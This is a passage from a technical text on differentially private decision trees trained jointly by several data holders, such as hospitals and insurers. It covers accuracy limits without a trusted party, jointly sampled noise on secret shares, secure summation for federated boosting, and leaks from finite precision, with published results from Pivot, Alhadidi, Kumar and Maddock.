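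A trusted party who knew both bits could give the right answer with probability λ/(1 + λ), by randomised response. The hospital and the insurer cannot do as well on their own. Take an exchange of messages that leads them to conclude "match", and write p₀₀, p₀₁, p₁₀ and p₁₁ for its probability under the four combinations of bits. Each party chooses its messages using only its own bit and the messages so far. Each probability is therefore the product of a factor that depends on the hospital's bit and a factor that depends on the insurer's, which means that

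p₀₀ · p₁₁ = p₀₁ · p₁₀

With a trusted party, the four probabilities could be in the proportions λ, 1, 1, λ, which break this rule. The best proportions that obey it are λ², λ, λ, 1, and they limit the accuracy to

(λ² + 1) / (λ² + 2λ + 1) = (1 + λ²) / (1 + λ)²

The parties reach this limit if each applies randomised response to its own bit and they compare the results. Goyal and colleagues also found the limit for computing whether both bits are 1. The table shows the probability of a correct answer.

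| ε | Trusted party | Do the bits match? | Are both bits 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 50.1% | 51.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 91.0% | 91.2% |

They proved that any yes-or-no function whose answer depends on both parties' inputs contains one of these two problems, and therefore loses accuracy without a trusted party.

The loss can be much larger for counts. Suppose the hospital holds A for all 1,000 patients, the insurer holds the diagnoses, and they want to count the sick patients with A's first value at ε = 1. The hospital can apply randomised response to its values and send the results to the insurer, which can combine them with the true diagnoses and add a little Laplace noise before publishing. The typical error on the count of 300 is about 20, compared with 1.4 for a trusted party. With a million patients in the same proportions, the error would be about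 640, while the trusted party's would still be 1.4.

Cryptography removes this loss if the parties accept computational differential privacy, a weaker definition whose guarantee has to hold only against observers with realistic computing power. The parties can then use a secure protocol to run the algorithm that a trusted party would have run, with the same accuracy. Goyal and colleagues showed that any noticeable improvement on the limits above requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. General secure computation needs oblivious transfer, a stronger assumption, and they left open whether an assumption between the two would be enough.

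### Adding noise to one count

Two hospitals that hold different patients lose much less accuracy, because each can compute its part of a count exactly. Suppose they have 180 and 120 of the 300 sick patients with A's first value, and ε = 0.1. In the simplest method, each hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to its own count and publishes the result. Each patient is in only one count, so the total ε is 0.1. The typical error is 14 for each count and 20 for their sum. The error of the sum grows with the square root of the number of data holders.

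| Data holders | Error with separate noise | Error with a single joint noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 10 | 45 | 14 |
| 100 | 141 | 14 |
| 1,000 (one patient each) | 447 | 14 |

Wang and colleagues have each data holder add noise separately when building their private trees, because this needs less communication than cryptography and is simpler to implement. In one version, every data holder publishes noisy counts for the candidate splits. In another, each does part of the search for the best split on its own records, which needs fewer messages and less noise. The second version was more accurate on most of their data sets.

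The hospitals could also divide the noise between them and use a secure protocol to reveal only the total. This is easy with Gaussian noise, because two independent Gaussian noises with half the variance add up to one with the full variance. The total then has enough noise to protect patients from outsiders. But the first hospital can subtract its own noise and its own 180, which leaves the other hospital's 120 with only half the intended variance. To protect their patients from each other, both hospitals must add noise with the full variance, which again makes the error in the total √2 times as large as with a single noise.

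Dividing the noise works better with many data holders. If there are k of them and at most t collude by pooling what they know, each can add a 1/(k − t) share of the required variance. The error is then √(k/(k − t)) times that of a single noise draw. With 100 hospitals, this is 5% more if up to ten collude and 41% more if up to 50 do. If each hospital added the full noise separately, the error would be ten times that of a single draw.

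Laplace noise also divides into independent pieces, but once a party subtracts its own piece, the remaining noise no longer has a Laplace distribution. With two hospitals, the density of the remaining noise is infinite at zero, so neither hospital's data has a finite ε guarantee against the other.

Two hospitals can get a single noise by sampling it on secret shares. Pivot, the system in *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models* (2020), computes Laplace noise from a random number u between −1/2 and 1/2:

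noise = −(Δ/ε) · sgn(u) · ln(1 − 2|u|)

For the count of 300, the hospitals could proceed as follows:

1. Each picks a random number from 0 to 65,535 and keeps it as its share. The sum, wrapped round at 65,536, is uniformly random if at least one hospital picked uniformly, and neither hospital knows it.
2. The protocol rescales this sum to get shares of u and computes shares of the noise. If u is 0.3, the noise is −10 × ln 0.4 = 9.16.
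3. Each hospital adds its share of the noise to its share of 300, and they reveal the total, 309.16.

The first hospital can subtract its 180 and get 129.16, but it cannot tell how much of this is noise. The error is 14, the same as with a trusted party, and the ε = 0.1 guarantee holds against both the public and the other hospital.

### The running time of the noise

Pettai and Laud measured how much time such noise adds in a three-server system. The system assumes that at most one server is corrupt and that a corrupt server still follows the protocol. The table gives running times for 200,000 rows. The last column is for a version that gives each row its own privacy budget, so a query uses up only the budgets of the rows it covers.

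| Query | No noise | With noise | With noise and a budget for each row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.9 s | 1.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Average | 1.0 s | 4.4 s | 6.5 s |
| Correlation | 4.4 s | 6.4 s | 8.5 s |

Adding noise to a count took about 0.36 seconds, whatever the size of the table, because the servers generate one random value and compute one logarithm. An average takes longer because the servers must first clip every value to a fixed range, which requires two comparisons per row. Class counts in a tree need no clipping.

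Budgets for individual rows let a hospital ask more questions, because a query about older patients does not use up the budget of younger ones. The servers silently leave out any row whose budget is too low, since announcing this would reveal something about the row. If a patient has several rows, the servers must also match the rows to the patient, which increased the time for a count over 10,000 rows from 0.8 seconds to 6.1.

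### Choosing splits jointly

Generating the noise for leaf counts thus adds fairly little overhead. Choosing a split privately is harder, because the exponential mechanism needs the scores for the combined data, which nobody may see. *Secure Distributed Framework for Achieving ε-Differential Privacy* (Alhadidi, Mohammed and colleagues, 2012) describes a protocol for two semi-honest parties that hold the same attributes for different patients. It begins with all the records in one group and every attribute at its most general value, such as "any job". At each step the parties choose one value to refine, for example by splitting "any job" into white-collar and blue-collar. After a fixed number of steps they publish noisy class counts for the resulting groups. Anyone can then train a tree on these counts without using more of the privacy budget.

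The score is Max, the number of records classified correctly when each group is assigned its most common class. The parties cannot compute it by adding up their own scores. If one hospital has 10 sick and 8 healthy patients in a group and the other has 3 and 9, their scores of 10 and 9 add up to 19, but the combined group of 13 sick and 17 healthy patients scores 17.

In the earlier tree with a total ε of 0.1, the choice at the root got 0.0167, and the scores were 750 for A and 650 for B. The protocol would make this choice in five steps:

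1. The hospitals enter their class counts into a garbled circuit, which adds them up and computes each score. It outputs the scores as shares.
2. The hospitals compute shares of each candidate's weight, exp(εu/2), where u is its score. The weights are 518 for A and 225 for B. The method is the one Lindell and Pinkas used for logarithms, a Taylor series and oblivious polynomial evaluation.
3. Another circuit adds the weights and gives the hospitals shares of the total, 743.
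4. The hospitals jointly draw a random number between 0 and 743, which neither knows.
5. A last circuit adds up the weights one by one and outputs the first candidate at which the running total reaches the random number.

The protocol draws a random number from the range up to 743. A number up to 518 selects A and a larger one selects B, so the hospitals choose A 70% of the time, as a trusted party would. Using this range avoids dividing each weight by the total, which is difficult on shares. Both hospitals then learn which one was selected and regroup their own patients without cryptography.

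Half the privacy budget goes to these choices and half to the final counts. Each hospital adds its own Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to its counts and sends the result to the other. At ε = 1, the noise in each combined count has a standard deviation of 4.0, compared with 2.8 if the hospitals jointly added a single draw of noise.

Alhadidi and colleagues tested the method on the Adult data with ten refinements, 30,162 training records and 15,060 test records. C4.5 was 85.3% accurate on the original data, and always predicting the lower income was 75.5% accurate. On the private table, C4.5 was about 82.7% accurate at ε = 1 and at best about 79% at ε = 0.1. It therefore kept most of its accuracy gain over always predicting the lower income at ε = 1, but only about a third at ε = 0.1.

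The running time of the full protocol was not measured but estimated at 37.5 minutes, assuming 469 bits per weight and 0.02 seconds per public-key operation, a figure from a Pentium III processor. Newer processors are much faster, but the estimate leaves out a larger problem, the size of the numbers involved. With 30,162 records and a privacy budget of about 0.02 per choice, a weight can be as large as e³⁰⁰, and its Taylor series needs more than 300 terms. To work with whole numbers, the protocol multiplies the series by 10¹⁰ for every term, so the shares would have more than 10,000 bits. The equivalent method with jointly generated Gumbel noise would avoid such large numbers.

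### Trees on different attributes of the same people

*Secure Two-Party Protocol for Privacy-Preserving Classification via Differential Privacy* (Kumar, 2019) uses a joint exponential mechanism for two parties that hold different attributes of the same people. Both parties know the class labels. They exchange encrypted copies of their data, compute the information gain of their own attributes, and choose the winning attribute jointly. The owner of that attribute then picks the best way to divide its values. To score a division, the parties count the classes among the other party's encrypted values by testing encrypted values for equality and adding 1 to an encrypted counter for each match. The counters start with Laplace noise instead of zero.

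On the Adult data, accuracy rose from 54% with two attributes to 74% with all 14, which is below the 75.5% from always predicting the lower income. Accuracy also fell slightly as ε rose, although a larger ε means less noise, which should help. Training on 50,000 records took 48 minutes, and the time grew in proportion to the number of records. Categorical attributes took nearly half of that time, because the owner tries every way of dividing their values into two groups. There are 7 such divisions for an attribute with four values and 511 for one with ten.

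The privacy guarantee has gaps as well:

- The proof divides the budget equally among the levels and then gives the choice of attribute the square root of a level's share, although the text says half. With a total ε of 0.75 and 14 levels, each share is 0.054 and its square root is 0.23. The choices of attribute alone would use 3.2.
- The algorithm stops when all the records at a node have the same class. Lebeda and colleagues found the same error in eight other private tree algorithms.
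- After each split, the owner tells the other party how to divide its own records. If the hospital owns A, the insurer learns every patient's value of A, and noise in the counts cannot undo this.

Pivot avoids the last problem by keeping the list of patients at each node encrypted. Several parties hold the attributes, and one of them holds the labels. The parties compute with homomorphic encryption where they can and convert the results to secret shares for comparisons and divisions. The differentially private version makes the same queries as Friedman and Schuster's algorithm and divides the budget among them in the same way. The parties jointly generate Laplace noise for the counts and jointly run the exponential mechanism, with the Gini index as the score, to choose the splits. The mechanism compares a random number with every candidate's range, so the sequence of steps reveals nothing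 about the chosen split.

The experiments with Pivot left out the differential privacy noise, so they do not measure how accurate its trees are with it. They show that the cryptography barely affects accuracy, which was 82.15% on a set of credit card records both with and without it. For 200,000 records and three parties, training took about 35 minutes when the parties revealed the tree, and about 12 hours when they kept its cut points and leaf labels hidden.

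### Boosted trees across many data holders

Joint exponential mechanisms are impractical when thousands of people or hospitals take part. *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (Maddock, Cormode and colleagues, 2022) instead uses secure summation, which is much simpler. Each pair of participants can agree on a random mask, which one adds to its number and the other subtracts. The masks cancel when the server adds all the messages, so the server learns the total but no participant's individual number.

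Training a boosted tree requires only sums of the gradients g and h, so each participant computes its own gradients and sends them through secure summation. Either the servers add Gaussian noise to the totals, or each participant adds a little discrete noise so that the combined noise reaches the required level. For classification, one person can change the pair of sums by at most √(1 + 1/16) ≈ 1.03 in Euclidean distance.

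The noise must grow with the square root of the number of queries, so the main goal is to make few queries. Choosing splits greedily requires a histogram of the gradient sums for every attribute at every level, which takes T·m·d queries for T trees of depth d and m attributes. If the trees split at random, the participants need only the sums in the leaves, which take one query per tree. For 100 trees of depth 6 on Adult's 14 attributes, greedy splits take 8,400 queries and random splits take 100, so greedy splits would need about nine times as much noise.

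The table gives the AUC of depth-4 trees at ε = 0.5. The middle column is for trees built by drawing one random cut point per attribute and using noisy scores to choose among the attributes.

| Data | Greedy splits, 25 trees | Random cut points, 25 trees | Fully random splits, 300 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.756 | 0.800 | 0.849 |
| Credit scoring | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Adult | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.872 |

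Greedy methods did best with 25 to 50 trees, because each further tree added more noise than information.

Fully random splits work badly on skewed attributes with evenly spaced cut points, because most of the cut points fall where there are few people. Maddock and colleagues use the noisy sums of h to improve the cut points over the first few trees. They merge neighbouring intervals with small sums and halve those with large ones. On the credit data at ε = 1, this raised the AUC from 0.782 to 0.846.

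Boosting also needs a round of messages for each tree, which is slow with many participants. Maddock and colleagues therefore grow the trees in batches and update the predictions only after each batch. With 200 trees in batches of 20, training takes 10 rounds instead of 200. At ε = 0.1, batching was more accurate than ordinary boosting on four of five data sets. When the noise is heavy, each boosted tree is fitted to errors that come partly from noise in earlier trees, and averaging the trees in a batch reduces the effect of that noise.

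### Noise with a limited number of digits

The proofs for Laplace and Gaussian noise assume exact real numbers, but protocols compute with a limited number of digits. Mironov showed in 2012 that the last digits of a noisy result can break the guarantee. The two hospitals have this problem when they sample noise jointly. They take the logarithm of a multiple of 1/32,768, so the noise has only a limited set of possible values. If that multiple is 13,107/32,768, the noise is 9.163060 and a true count of 300 is published as 309.163060. No possible noise value turns a true count of 301 into 309.163060, so an observer who sees all six decimals can rule out 301.

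Rounding the published count to a whole number removes most of this leak, but some remains at the extremes. A sum of 0 would make the noise infinite, so the hospitals have to redraw it. The largest possible noise is then 10 × ln 32,768 ≈ 104, so a published count of 405 is possible if the true count is 301 but not if it is 300. A true count of 301 produces 405 about once in 65,000 runs, and δ has to cover this and similar cases. Using more digits makes such cases rarer. Discrete noise takes only whole-number values, so it avoids the problem of the last digits. Researchers are still studying how several parties should sample continuous noise, as *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy* (2026) shows.

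Pettai and Laud also warn about overflow. If one patient's record pushes a secret-shared sum past the modulus, the result changes so much that no reasonable noise can hide it. Division by zero is just as revealing. The servers must therefore replace such results with default values before adding noise.

### Limits of the guarantee

Pivot's guarantee is computational. A participant who stored all the encrypted messages and later broke the encryption could read the true records, regardless of ε. Recipients who see only the finished tree do not have these messages, so the noise protects patients from them even if they have unlimited computing power. Three servers can avoid relying on encryption by using secret sharing, if at most one of them is corrupt. The limits found by Goyal and colleagues show that two parties do not have this option.

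Malicious parties can also tamper with the noise. If hospitals add noise separately, one that leaves it out exposes only its own patients. If many participants each add a small part of the noise, one that adds nothing weakens everyone's protection, so the others have to count it among the t colluders and add more. If the parties sample the noise jointly on shares, it stays random as long as one party picks its number honestly, but a malicious party could alter its shares later in the calculation.

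The extended version of Pivot attaches a tag to every shared number to detect tampering. The parties hold shares of the number a and of its tag a·Δ, where Δ is a key that none of them knows. A party that adds 50 to its share of a would have to add 50Δ to its share of the tag, which it cannot compute, so the others detect the change and stop. Each party also publishes an encrypted copy of its data before training and proves at every step, without revealing the data, that it used the same data. Pettai and Laud guessed that protecting their noisy queries against malicious parties would change the amount of communication by at most a factor of about two, apart from a resource-intensive preparation phase.

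None of these checks can verify that the input records are true. Differential privacy limits the damage from a few false records, since each one changes the probability of any tree by at most a factor of e^ε. At ε = 0.1, this factor is at most about 2.7 for ten false records and 22,000 for a hundred. A hospital that invents half the data can therefore still control what the tree looks like.
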